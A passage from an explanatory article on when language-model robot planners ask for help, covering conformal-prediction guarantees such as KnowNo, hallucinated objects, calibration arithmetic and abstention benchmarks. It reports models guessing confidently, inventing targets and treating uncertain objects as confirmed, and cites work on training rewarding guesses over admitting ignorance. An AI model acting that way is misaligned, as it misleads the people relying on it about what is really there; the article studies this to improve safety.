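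However, noise also hides everything else in the picture. A model might correctly recognize a cooker and a sink, then add a dishwasher because the three usually go together. If noise hid the cooker and the sink, the dishwasher would disappear from the description, and the test would count the error as visual. This may have happened in one of the paper's own examples, where the model invented a baseball glove and the attention weights pointed to a baseball, which looks nothing like a glove but often appears with one. Noise also made the descriptions shorter, which left less room for any false objects. The 80% is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the share of errors due to misleading appearance, and it applies only to images chosen because they cause errors.

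The two studies also used different tasks. One used yes-or-no questions, which name the object, as a visitor names the dishwasher. The other used free descriptions, where the model has to supply objects itself, as it does when told to "wash the mug". A single percentage split between vision and language probably won't hold for both tasks.

A third study supports a mixed account. *Revisit What You See* (Cho and Kim, 2025) examined 190 points at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote a false object into a description. With the image present, the false object necessarily outscored the real ones, because the model chose the top-scoring word. It still outscored them on average when the researchers removed the image and kept the description so far. The preceding words were apparently enough to favour it, although the model had generated those words with the image present. In 95.8% of cases, at least one real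 object was also among the top 500 of about 152,000 candidate tokens. This is of little use to a help trigger, because the 500th candidate has a tiny probability.

Attention weights don't show whether a model invents an object because of language patterns or because of something in the image. If the simplest language explanation were right, the model would draw less on the image when it invents an object. Zohrabi and colleagues found this pattern in overall averages for LLaVA-1.5, but real objects tend to come early in a description, when attention to the image is high, and false ones come later. When they compared words at the same position, attention to the image was usually as high for false objects as for real ones, or higher. This counts against the simple language explanation, but it doesn't establish a visual cause, since some image patches attract a lot of attention without providing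 useful information.

Both causes seem able to produce confident errors, and for the help trigger, that confidence matters more than the cause. On the visual side, Che and colleagues tested a method that flags an object as false when the model was uncertain while writing it. On deliberately difficult images, its accuracy was between 49% and 51% on three models. For LLaVA-1.5, labelling every object as real would have scored 54%. Uncertainty therefore did not help distinguish real objects from false ones on these images.

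The *NoLan* result is limited evidence about confidence, because two sets of output probabilities can be close whether both strongly favour the same wrong answer or both are evenly split. Studies without any images provide better evidence that language alone can produce confident errors.

### Confident errors about known facts

A model that is confidently wrong may have learned something false. To exclude that explanation, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested three families of language models using only trivia questions that the model being tested had answered correctly six times out of six. When they asked these questions again after a harmless introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, some answers changed from right to wrong. They call such an error CHOKE ("certain hallucinations overriding known evidence") if the model was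 highly certain of it.

One of several measures of certainty was the probability of the answer's first token. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the basic version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the version trained further to follow instructions. If one option scored 0.9, a help trigger with a threshold of 0.21 would not activate, because no other option could score above 0.1.

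A later, larger study with the same first author, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 ordinary prompts, including requests from imagined users and plain instructions to be accurate. Between 9% and 43% of errors on known facts were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. The cut-off for high certainty was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers set it strictly to avoid exaggerating the problem.

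The percentages are shares of errors. The models got only 3% to 14% of the known questions wrong after a change of prompt, so confident errors probably made up a few per cent of those questions at most. In one example, Mistral had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but after an instruction to stick to facts, it answered "Pacific Ocean", where most of the famous trenches are.

Both studies used only text and fairly small models from 2024, so applying their results to robots is an inference. A robot's planner works with a description or an image of the room, which might correct a wrong expectation, while a trivia question includes no such evidence. On the other hand, a model that gets a fact wrong after reliably getting it right resembles a planner that has a correct list of objects and still adds an absent one. Size alone did not solve the problem in these tests, as Gemma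 2 with 27 billion parameters was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion version, or slightly more.

### Why models guess

Training that rewards guessing may explain why a planner produces a doubtful step instead of reporting that something is missing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

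They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and taking off t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A step that depends on a dishwasher with a 10% chance of existing would then score 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 on average, and reporting the problem would be the better choice.

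This explains guesses better than it explains high scores, since a model can guess with a low probability. Kalai and colleagues partly explain the scores. They reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions with options A to D, a format close to KnowNo's. Before reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred outputs, the probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often it was right. Afterwards they matched less well. But further training doesn't always make a visible difference. In KnowNo's kitchen tasks, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L asked for help as often as the original and had almost the same rate of correct plans.

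Even good calibration would not be enough. Kalai and colleagues show that learning general patterns can't keep a model from making errors about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Whether a particular kitchen has a dishwasher is a fact of this kind. A model can make a good guess from the general pattern, but it can only find out by observing the kitchen.

### Why asking the planner again may not help

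Running the planner many times and checking whether its answers agree, as CLARA does, can compensate for an unreliable score when the errors are independent. But runs on the same scene description share one observation and one set of learned expectations, so they can all wrongly assume that the same absent object is present.

Running the planner repeatedly on the same input only estimates the probabilities it already assigns. If the planner gives the dishwasher a probability of 0.96, about 19 of 20 runs will choose it, and all 20 will do so about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). Strong agreement between runs therefore confirms that the planner prefers the dishwasher but adds no evidence that one is present.

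Changing the prompt is a better test because it can change the probabilities. It can still fail. In some KnowNo scenes, Ren and colleagues never got the correct option in 20 runs with varied prompts. They scored each option by how often it came up, so the correct one scored zero. No trigger setting can recover such an option, and past a certain point, asking for more help no longer improved the success rate. Those scenes had ambiguous instructions and no missing objects, so they show that varied prompts can produce the same error, but not how often this happens when an expected object such as a dishwasher is missing.

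The text-only studies suggest that varied prompts catch some confident errors and miss others. For each pair of prompt types, Simhi and colleagues took the errors that occurred under either type and measured what share occurred under both. This overlap was 30% to 50% across all errors, so a change of wording often turned a wrong answer into a right one. For highly certain errors alone, the overlap on one question set was 26% to 41% when certainty was measured by token probability, compared with 5% to 14% for random groups of errors of the same size. Confident errors are therefore more persistent than chance would predict, but most were not confident errors under both wordings.

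Resampling also helped only one of two versions of Mistral. On that question set, 40% of the basic model's errors were highly certain when certainty was measured by token probability, but only 20% were when it was measured by whether several sampled answers agreed in meaning. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 29% and 31%. The earlier CHOKE study compared three filters that withhold an answer when the model seems uncertain, and the one based on varied samples let through the most errors.

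### Confidence still carries information

The main objection to this argument is that confidence scores work on average. In *HACK*, right answers were more certain than wrong ones across the whole range of thresholds. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found the same for images when they tested four vision-language models on three sets of questions, using seven measures of confidence. On unaltered images, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are the medians of the seven measures for each combination of model and question set. For the question set that asked only whether an object was in the picture, the range was 73% to 80%.

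That is far better than guessing, and worth using. But it also means that in a fifth to a quarter of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer about an object's presence, the wrong answer gets at least as high a confidence score. A help trigger's task is harder, because it has to work on each answer without a right one to compare it with.

Raising the confidence threshold for asking for help can catch some of these errors. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, catching about 80% of the errors on known facts would mean questioning every answer with a probability below 0.9, including many correct ones. The remaining errors, about a fifth, would still be missed because their probabilities are 0.9 or higher.

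## What a guaranteed success rate leaves uncovered

KnowNo's coverage guarantee holds however poor the planner's scores are, but it doesn't solve the problem of confident errors. It limits how often the planner rules out the correct option, not which cases this happens in. With a target of 85%, the planner can rule out the correct option in 15% of cases, and those can include every instruction that involves a missing dishwasher. The robot would then meet its target without ever asking about a missing dishwasher. A false scene description is worse, because the people who label the calibration cases may not notice the error.

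### An average over all cases

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, overall coverage is a weighted average of the coverage in each group of cases, so some groups can fall below the target. Suppose a designer sorts cases into two groups. In a false-object case, the planner strongly favours a step that depends on a hallucinated object. All other cases are ordinary. If h is the share of false-object cases, then

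overall coverage = h × (coverage in false-object cases) + (1 − h) × (coverage in ordinary cases).

The guarantee applies only to the left-hand side, which must be at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerable error rate. Coverage in ordinary cases can't exceed 100%, so the most that follows for the other group is

coverage in false-object cases ≥ 1 − ε ÷ h.

With ε = 0.15 and h = 0.05, the right-hand side is −2, so it guarantees nothing. It is positive only when false-object cases make up more than 15% of the total, and at 20% it guarantees only 25% coverage. To guarantee 90% coverage for a kind of error that makes up 5% of cases, the designer would have to set ε to 0.005, an overall target of 99.5%. A robot with that target would probably ask about almost everything.

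### Four hundred calibration cases

With 400 calibration cases and ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 341st smallest score, which leaves 59 scores above it. A large score means that the planner assigned low confidence to the correct option.

Suppose that 20 of the 400 cases are false-object cases like the mug example, where the correct choice was "an option not listed here" and had a confidence of 0.04. Each scores about 0.96. If no ordinary case scores that high, these cases fill the top 20 of the 59 places, and the threshold is still an ordinary case's score.

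These cases shift the threshold slightly. With them included, the designer uses the 341st smallest score among the other 380 cases instead of the 324th. The threshold might fall from 0.24 to 0.21, so the robot would ask a few more questions about bowls and drawers. It would still not ask about the dishwasher, because that option scored 0.88 and no other scored above 0.05.

Suppose the robot receives 1,000 instructions with the same mix of cases. About 50 are false-object cases, and if they resemble the 20 in the calibration set, the robot takes a wrong action without asking in all 50. Of the 950 ordinary cases, the prediction set contains the correct option in about 850. Overall coverage is therefore about 85%, which meets the guarantee.

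With 80 false-object cases in the calibration set, only 320 ordinary cases remain, so the 341st smallest score belongs to a false-object case. The threshold falls to about 0.04, or below 0.01 if the planner was more confident. The robot then asks for help whenever a second option reaches that threshold, which happens nearly every time.

For situations in between, the table gives the share of each group in the calibration set whose correct option passes the threshold. These shares hold if every false-object case scores higher than every ordinary one.

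| False-object cases among the 400 | Score that sets the threshold | Ordinary cases covered | False-object cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 341st of 400 ordinary cases | 85% | None to cover |
| 20 | 341st of 380 ordinary cases | 90% | 0% |
| 40 | 341st of 360 ordinary cases | 95% | 0% |
| 59 | Highest of 341 ordinary cases | 100% | 0% |
| 80 | 21st of 80 false-object cases | 100% | 26% |

If a designer adds false-object cases to the calibration set to make the robot ask about them, the first 59 only make it ask more questions about ordinary instructions. Even with 80, the prediction set contains the correct option in only about a quarter of false-object cases. The robot may well ask in the others too, because the threshold is so low that several wrong options also pass it. The person is then offered no correct option and stops the robot. This counts as a failure under the guarantee,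 although it is much better than the robot trying to open a dishwasher that isn't there.

These figures leave out KnowNo's adjustment for a fixed calibration set. If the designer calibrates for an error rate of about 11%, as Ren and colleagues did, the 357th smallest score sets the threshold, and up to 43 cases can go uncovered instead of 59, which is still more than enough to include all 20 false-object cases.

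KnowNo's own calibration sets were probably close to the first row of the table. Ren and colleagues generated them by drawing at random from scenes, goals and instructions they had specified. None of the kitchen instruction types was a request for a missing object, although some of the planner's options included one. In a scene with only a top and a middle drawer, for example, one option was to put the Coke in the bottom drawer.

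An average success rate can also hide a consistent bias. In one example, someone asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer when the counter held a Coke and a Sprite and there were two drawers. Only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, passed KnowNo's threshold. The simulated person happened to want this, so it counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the model's bias towards the top drawer. If the person had wanted the middle drawer, the robot would still have chosen the top one without asking.

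### When the calibration labels repeat the error

So far, the labels have been correct. In the 20 false-object cases, somebody knew the kitchen had no dishwasher and marked "an option not listed here" as the right answer. Now suppose the object detector has mistaken the white cupboard door for a dishwasher. A person who labels the case from the scene description alone marks "put the mug in the dishwasher" as correct. The planner gave that option 0.88, so the case scores 0.12.

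The mistake now looks like a success, so the 20 cases are near the bottom of the list instead of taking 20 places at the top. The threshold therefore moves in the opposite direction from when they were at the top.

| Treatment of the 20 cases | Score that sets the threshold, among the 380 ordinary cases |
|---|---|
| The designer leaves them out | 324th smallest |
| The designer labels them by what is in the kitchen | 341st smallest |
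| The designer labels them by the false scene description | 321st smallest |

With false labels, the robot asks slightly less often than if the designer had never collected these cases. The coverage guarantee still holds mathematically, but it only guarantees agreement with the labels. Collecting more such cases wouldn't help, because their labels would contain the same error. A person labeling the cases while standing in the kitchen would notice the error, and Ren and colleagues expect future robots to collect calibration data from the people they live with.

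"Robots That Ask For Help" lists as its primary limitation that the guarantee assumes "environments (objects) are fully grounded in the text input to the LLM". The text given to the language model must correctly describe what is there. The researchers kept this assumption true in their experiments. On the table of toy food, the detector had trouble telling the peanut butter from the meat patty, so they changed the mix of scenes to keep such items apart. This is reasonable in a test of the planner, but the reported success rates therefore exclude the errors the detector would have made.

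The guarantee assumes that the scene description is accurate, so it still covers some hallucinated objects. If a visitor asks for a dishwasher and the description correctly omits one, the guarantee applies, and the robot's failure counts toward the 15% failure rate that the designer agreed to tolerate. If the detector wrongly reports a dishwasher, the guarantee does not apply, and the failure is in addition to that 15%.

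### From correct plans to finished tasks

In the kitchen experiment, with a target of 0.85, KnowNo's success rate was 0.87 for plans but only 0.76 for tasks. Controller failures account for most of the gap. Ren and colleagues estimate that the robot's controller carried out about 86% of actions successfully, and 0.87 × 0.86 is about 0.75. On the table of toy food, the robot failed to pick up or place food only once in 50 trials, and the two rates were almost the same, at 0.76 for plans and 0.74 for tasks.

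The kitchen gap therefore confirms that a guarantee about plans doesn't extend to tasks, but it can't be used to estimate how often hallucinated objects cause failures. For some of the harder kitchen tasks, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the researchers scripted the robot's movements and assumed that the objects' locations were known, so the robot did not have to establish that there was a microwave.

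A task succeeds if the prediction set contains the correct option, the scene description is right, the person answers correctly and the controller works. The chance of failure can't be larger than the sum of the chances that each of these goes wrong, so

P(task succeeds) ≥ 1 − ε − P(description wrong) − P(person answers wrongly) − P(controller fails).

Suppose that ε is 0.15, the controller fails 14% of the time, the description is wrong in 5% of cases and the person answers wrongly in 3%. The last two figures are invented. The guaranteed success rate then falls from 85% to 63%. The actual rate may be higher, because several errors can occur in the same task, but conformal prediction controls only the first of the four error rates.

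### New kitchens and mistaken people

The guarantee also requires that new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases. A designer might calibrate a robot in offices, where nearly every kitchen has a dishwasher, and then sell it to people in small flats. If the share of false-object cases rises from 5% to 20% and the threshold stays the same, coverage in the ordinary cases is still about 90%, but overall coverage falls to about 72% (0.80 × 0.895). The robot cannot detect this drop from its confidence scores, because the planner is just as confident in the flats as it was in the offices.

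A smaller version of the problem can arise within one task. KnowNo's calibration for longer tasks uses sequences in which every earlier step was correct. Once the robot has tried to open the white cupboard as if it were a dishwasher, it is in a situation that the calibration data did not include. The theorem still holds, because the whole sequence already counts as a failure, but it is no longer useful for predicting whether the robot will ask for help at the next step.

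For the task to succeed, the person must also answer correctly, and Ren and colleagues do not model human error. If the threshold were low enough, both "put the mug in the dishwasher" and "an option not listed here" could pass, and the robot would ask the visitor to choose. A visitor who believes there is a dishwasher would choose the first option. The task would then fail even though the prediction set contained the correct option and the robot asked for help. This error is more likely with missing objects than with ambiguous references, since a person who names a missing object is often mistaken about it, while someone choosing between two bowls usually knows which one they want.

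Similar assumptions appear in later planners. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) combines a language model with a conventional planner that splits a mission into smaller tasks. When the language model's prediction set contains more than one action, the system first requests a different task from the conventional planner and asks a person for help only if there isn't one. With Llama 2 13B and a target of 90%, this reduced requests for help to 9% of cases, compared with 81% for KnowNo.

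For their guarantee, however, Wang and colleagues assume that the robot knows the location and label of every object, that its skills work without error and that users answer faithfully. They also assume that every mission is feasible, which excludes a request for a missing dishwasher. The language model chooses from a fixed set of actions that the designers build from the known objects (17 actions in the experiments). It can't choose an action on an absent object unless the list of known objects wrongly includes that object.

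They mention robust conformal prediction as a way to relax the requirement that new missions come from the same mix, but leave it for other work. The method keeps the guarantee for any mix that is close enough to the original by a chosen statistical measure of distance. It would suit a gradual change better than a move to a type of home where a common appliance is usually missing.

### A guarantee for each kind of error

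A guarantee for every individual instruction would be better, but it is impossible without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that if inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees 85% coverage for every input, whatever the source of the data, must include each conceivable answer at least 85% of the time. This is because a finite set of past cases can't rule out an unusual answer in a kitchen unlike any of them. For the mug, the prediction set would usually have to include throwing it in the bin. The usual compromise, also described in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), is a guarantee for each of several groups.

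In the simplest version, the designer sorts the calibration cases into groups and computes a separate threshold for each, using the same calculation as before but only that group's scores. With 20 false-object cases and ε = 0.15, the threshold comes from the 18th smallest score. The group needs at least six cases, because with five or fewer the required score would be past the end of the list and the robot would have to keep every option.

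To choose the threshold, however, the robot must first identify which group a new case belongs to. It can easily determine whether an instruction mentions a drawer, but not whether the case involves a hallucinated object, because that depends on whether the object is there. If the robot could determine that, it would not need a special threshold and could just report that the kitchen has no dishwasher.

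Grouping cases by their correct answer avoids part of this problem. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) treats this as a special case of a more general method. The designer would calibrate "an option not listed here" only on cases where it was the right answer, and the other options on the remaining cases. When a new instruction arrives, the software compares each option with the threshold for that option, so it doesn't need to know the right answer in advance.

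Suppose the special threshold is 0.02 and the ordinary one is 0.24. In the mug example, the dishwasher (0.88) and "an option not listed here" (0.04) both pass, so the robot asks for help. The other three options are still ruled out. Only the calibration has changed, not the planner's scores.

This seems a sensible change to KnowNo, but it has drawbacks. The fifth option would also pass the low threshold of 0.02 in many ordinary cases, and each time the robot would ask an unnecessary question. The group would also mix different problems, because "An option not listed here" is the right answer both when an object is missing and when the planner failed to list the drawer the person wanted. A guarantee of 85% for the combined group could still leave most of the missing objects uncovered. The method also needs correct labels, so it doesn't help when the detector reports a dishwasher that isn't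 there.

Narrower groups require more data. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) notes that the standard method, which sets one threshold per group, gives exact guarantees but doesn't allow groups to overlap. In practice they do overlap, as when an instruction is ambiguous and also names something that isn't there. Bairaktari and colleagues' method allows overlapping groups, and groups to which a case belongs only with some probability. Its coverage error shrinks with the square root of the average number of cases per group, so halving it takes four times as many cases. They tested the method on income prediction and toxic comment detection, not on robots.

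For a robot, those extra cases would have to include many kinds of missing objects, and more of them than ordinary recordings would supply. If 5% of instructions mention an object that isn't there, collecting 400 such cases would take about 8,000 ordinary recordings. A designer could instead create these cases by removing objects from scenes, as Chakraborty and colleagues did. The guarantee would then apply to artificial removals, which may differ from the absences a robot encounters in people's homes.

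### Two attempts to widen the guarantee

Some later work tries to reduce how often robots ask for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025), for example, trains a planner to produce smaller prediction sets and reports fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. Because the target success rate is still an average, this training does not specifically reward keeping the correct option in rare and difficult cases. Other researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to things that KnowNo takes for granted, including object detection, as in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025). Two of these attempts concern what a robot recognizes and what it can do.

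*Seeing with Partial Certainty* (Xu, Kamat and Menassa, 2025) applies conformal prediction to place recognition for robots that assist people with disabilities. A person describes a room, and a vision-language model measures how well the description matches an overhead image of each room in the building. The rooms that match well enough form the prediction set, and the robot asks for more information if the set contains more than one room.

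The test covered 1,504 rooms on 43 building floors. The task was hard because floors had about 35 rooms on average. A robot that took the best match without asking chose the right room about 12% of the time. When a model was prompted to choose the set of possible rooms directly, the robot asked for help in 15% of cases and succeeded in about 19%. With conformal prediction and the same amount of help, it succeeded in 31%.

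The method guarantees that the prediction set contains the intended room at the chosen rate. The guarantee does not cover which objects are in the room. It also depends on the room existing, because the method matches each description to one of the available images and has no option for "none of these". If someone asks for the study in a house without one, the robot may take them to a bedroom with a desk.

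The labels have a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues used LLaVA, a vision-language model, instead of people to describe each image, and treated its description as the correct match. If LLaVA added an armchair that wasn't in the picture, the armchair became part of the label, and the system still scored a success when it matched the description to that image. Xu and colleagues argue that the calibration and test cases follow the same distribution because the same model produced both. This makes the guarantee valid for LLaVA's descriptions, but not necessarily for people's.

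*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The system starts with a policy, a model trained on demonstrations that directly produces the arm's movements. It works in four steps:

1. The policy proposes ten possible sequences of movements.
2. A world model, which is a learned simulator, predicts what the cameras would see after each one.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole".
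4. A second vision-language model, the verifier, scores how well each description fits the instruction. It also scores "none of the above".

Conformal prediction then sets a threshold for the verifier's scores. The robot follows KnowNo's rule for whether to act or ask a question, except when "none of the above" is the only option that passes the threshold. In that case, it asks a person to take control and uses the person's corrections to train the policy further.

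This is closer to what the mug example needs. The options are predicted results of actions the robot can take, not just plausible sentences. If the world model is accurate, none of the ten predictions will show a mug inside a dishwasher, and "none of the above" should get the highest score. But the experiments did not test missing objects. The tasks were to put a cup in one of two bins, insert a block into one of two holes and, in simulation, place a nut on a peg.

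The researchers also changed how the verifier produces its scores, because its raw scores were overconfident. The model first lists what the person might mean and gives each meaning a probability. It then scores the outcomes separately for each meaning, and the system combines them:

score of an outcome = sum over meanings of (score given that meaning × probability of that meaning).

Suppose someone wants the block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten predictions show it going into the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the verifier strongly favours that outcome. If the model allows for the person being left-handed, some of the score moves to "none of the above". This works because the instruction is ambiguous. A visitor's request for the dishwasher is clear, so considering other meanings would add little doubt, and the doubt would have to come from the predicted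 outcomes instead.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* assumes in its formal statement of the guarantee that the descriptions faithfully represent the results of the actions. It also assumes that the world model's predictions always match what would happen. The researchers trained the physical robot's world model on 350 runs of the task. A model trained only on scenes with two bins might predict a cup landing in a bin that somebody has since removed. The description would then report success, and nothing in it would lead the verifier to reject the action. The false belief that the bin is present would come from the world model, not the scene description.

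The results suggest how much these assumptions matter. The table gives success rates after the extra training, against a target of 85%.

| Task | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Block into a hole | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |
| Nut onto a peg (simulated) | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |

The researchers attribute the lower rates on the block and nut tasks to the difficulty of simulating precise contact between objects. By this account, the tasks that missed the target were those where the world model was least reliable. The cup task met the target on average, but its rate was higher for clear instructions than for ambiguous ones. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 90% and 80% is two trials and may be chance, but an average guarantee permits such differences.

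The study checks coverage separately for clear instructions, ambiguous instructions and cases where the policy can't do the task, which is good practice that few studies of help triggers follow. But it uses one threshold for all three types, set from 80 calibration cases. The threshold is the 69th smallest score, which leaves room for 11 uncovered cases. If the policy was incapable in 11 or fewer of the 80, the guarantee would allow the robot to miss all of them. The test set of 40 cases is also too small to measure coverage precisely for any one type. Even if the prediction set contained the right answer in 17 of 20 cases of one type, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

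## Which errors prompt a request for help and which do not

A help trigger can respond to an error only if the error affects the confidence scores. In KnowNo, the robot asks for help when more than one option reaches the confidence threshold or when none does. An instruction that could refer to either of two mugs tends to prompt a request, but a dishwasher that the object detector has wrongly added to the scene description does not.

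### What each error does to the scores

If someone says "Bring me the mug" and there are two mugs on the counter, the planner's probability should divide between them, as it did between the two bowls in the microwave example. It should also divide between the possible meanings when the person leaves a preference unstated or gives a vague quantity such as "a few blocks".

A text-only planner cannot tell a false entry in the scene description from a true one. For example, two kitchens can have the same description listing a dishwasher, even though in one of them the detector has mistaken a cupboard for a dishwasher. The planner receives identical input in both kitchens and assigns identical scores, so the robot asks about the false dishwasher as often as the real one. Any adjustment that removes needless questions about real dishwashers also removes the questions about false ones. A planner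 that sees the camera image could in principle tell the two kitchens apart.

A borderline detection similarly reaches the planner without its uncertainty. Suppose the detector gives a dark shape a 0.55 chance of being a kettle and lists every object that scores above 0.50. The planner receives the word "kettle", just as it would if the score were 0.99. A description such as "possibly a kettle" would convey the uncertainty, although the planner might still ignore it.

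When a referent is missing, it is harder to predict whether the planner will ask for help, because that depends on how much probability "an option not listed here" gains. An object that the planner invents may be slightly easier to catch. If the person says only "Wash the mug", the sink is a valid alternative to the non-existent dishwasher. The scores may then be split between the two, and a question such as "Sink or dishwasher?" gives the person a chance to notice the mistake. When a visitor asks for the dishwasher by name, the sink does not fit the instruction.

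In the table below, the cells marked "measured" rest on experiments. All the others are inferences.

| Error | Example | Expected score pattern | Does the trigger fire? | What would catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous reference | "Bring me the mug", with two mugs present | Divided between the mugs | Often (measured) | The person's answer (measured) |
| Unstated preference | "Put the peanut butter on the plate I'd want", with tastes unknown | Divided between the plates | Often (measured) | The person's answer (measured) |
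| Vague quantity | "Put a few blocks in the bowl" | Divided between two and three blocks | Often (measured) | The person's answer (measured) |
| Borderline detection | A dark shape that may be a kettle | One high score if the description says only "kettle" | Only if the detector's doubt reaches the planner | A closer look at the object |
| Missing referent | "Put the mug in the dishwasher", with no dishwasher | One high score, or some weight on "an option not listed here" | Unreliably | Comparing the instruction with a correct scene description |
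| Object invented by the planner | "Wash the mug" becomes a plan to use a dishwasher | One high score, or a division between dishwasher and sink | Only if a real alternative scores well | Comparing the plan with a correct scene description |
| False entry in the scene description | The detector reports a cupboard as a dishwasher | Same as for a real dishwasher | No more often than for a real one | A second look at the room |
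| Wrong state or attribute | "Close the drawer", when it is already closed | One high score | Rarely | A check of the object's state as well as its presence |
| Physically impossible request | "Put the kettle inside the mug" | One high score, or low scores for several poor options | Unreliably | A check of sizes, or a simulation of the action |

The measured cells come from Ren and colleagues' tabletop and toy-food experiments with KnowNo. For the other six rows, the closest evidence comes from how models reply to instructions they should not carry out.

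### How often models object to a bad instruction

Yeke and colleagues built the RoboAbstention benchmark to measure abstention, which means declining to act by refusing, reporting a problem or asking a question. They took 1,250 images, 250 from each of five robotics datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each image and suggested others that were absent. The researchers then used fixed rules to identify grounds for abstention, such as several blocks that fit one description, and templates to turn these into 6,069 instructions in eight categories.

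Each model received an image, an instruction and a prompt that described a robot with a camera and a gripper. The prompt asked what the robot would do to complete the task and did not mention refusing. GPT-5.4 Mini classified each reply as acting or abstaining. Its classifications matched human judgments on 97.5% of a sample of 200 replies.

Of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, at 39.0%, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, at 9.2%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind developed for robots, abstained at a rate of 16.5%. The rates differ greatly between categories.

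| Category | Example | Instructions | Average of six models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | Hand over a rubber duck that isn't there | 1,250 | 41.3% | 10.4% to 75.2% |
| Subjective intent | Fetch the person's favourite drink | 242 | 25.0% | 5.0% to 60.3% |
| Contradictory | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 23.7% | 5.4% to 36.3% |
| Missing capability | Report whether an orange smells bad | 1,067 | 17.9% | 7.2% to 44.8% |
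| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 12.0% | 1.8% to 23.7% |
| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 11.6% | 3.6% to 28.5% |
| Physical infeasibility | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 9.3% | 2.0% to 26.0% |
| Ambiguous referent | Move "the wooden block" when there are several | 420 | 2.6% | 0.0% to 6.0% |

Models objected most often to missing objects and hardly ever to ambiguous references. GPT-5.4 did not object to any of the 420 ambiguous references. This order is almost the reverse of what the score patterns suggest, since a help trigger is unreliable for missing objects and should work best for ambiguous references.

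The 41.3% for missing referents probably overstates how well models would handle a missing dishwasher, because Yeke and colleagues instructed Claude to suggest absent objects that would be surprising in the scene, such as a rubber duck on a workbench. RoboAbstention does not include expected objects that happen to be absent, which are probably harder for models, as Chakraborty and colleagues' laundry tasks suggest.

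The 2.6% for ambiguous references reflects a strict standard. If someone asks for a wooden block and any block will do, picking the nearest one is reasonable and a question would be a nuisance, but RoboAbstention counts every such choice as a failure.

Searching raises a similar problem. Yeke and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Mini to sort GPT-5.4's 5,289 failures by type. In 287 of them, the reply proposed looking around for the object and then picking it up, which is often the right thing to do when an object may be just out of view. But even if all 287 were missing-referent cases and counted as correct, GPT-5.4's rate in that category would rise only from 10.4% to 33.4%.

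Most of its other failures are harder to excuse. In the largest group, 964 replies, it chose arbitrarily between possible targets. In another 702, it treated an uncertain object as confirmed by the image. In 430, it invented a target, such as a red card beside a box, and in 90 it substituted a similar object, such as a toy apple for a real one.

More reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini less likely to abstain when an instruction referred to a missing object. It abstained on 12.7% of these instructions with no extra reasoning and 4.6% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that longer deliberation may help a model construct a workaround instead of recognizing that it should stop. Model size made little difference, as the full GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions all had overall abstention rates between 12.5% and 14.2%.

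### Questions that a robot should not answer

A second benchmark uses questions instead of instructions. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, first had 50 people ask a robot questions about short videos of indoor scenes. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% could not be answered from the video. People may therefore often make requests that a robot should ask about, although most of these requests will not involve a missing object.

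The AbstainEQA benchmark has 1,636 questions that call for abstention and 1,636 that have answers. Models either watch a recording made while moving through a building or explore the building themselves before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the recordings, abstaining on 42.79% of the questions that called for it, while people abstained on 91.17%.

| Reason to abstain | Example | Range across six models | People |
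|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous reference | What is on "the white cabinet", when there are several? | 0.0% to 10.6% | 88.6% |
| Preference | Is the painting beautiful? | 0.3% to 15.1% | 75.2% |
| False presupposition | What is the absent teddy bear made of? | 0.9% to 39.7% | 94.2% |
| Physical action needed | What is inside the closed box? | 1.2% to 60.9% | 98.7% |
| Information unavailable | Who put the vase on the table? | 2.6% to 86.3% | 99.1% |

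Models again did worst on ambiguous references. Even the best on these, the small Qwen2.5-VL 7B, answered about nine out of ten. The strict standard is a weaker excuse here, since people usually declined to answer the same questions.

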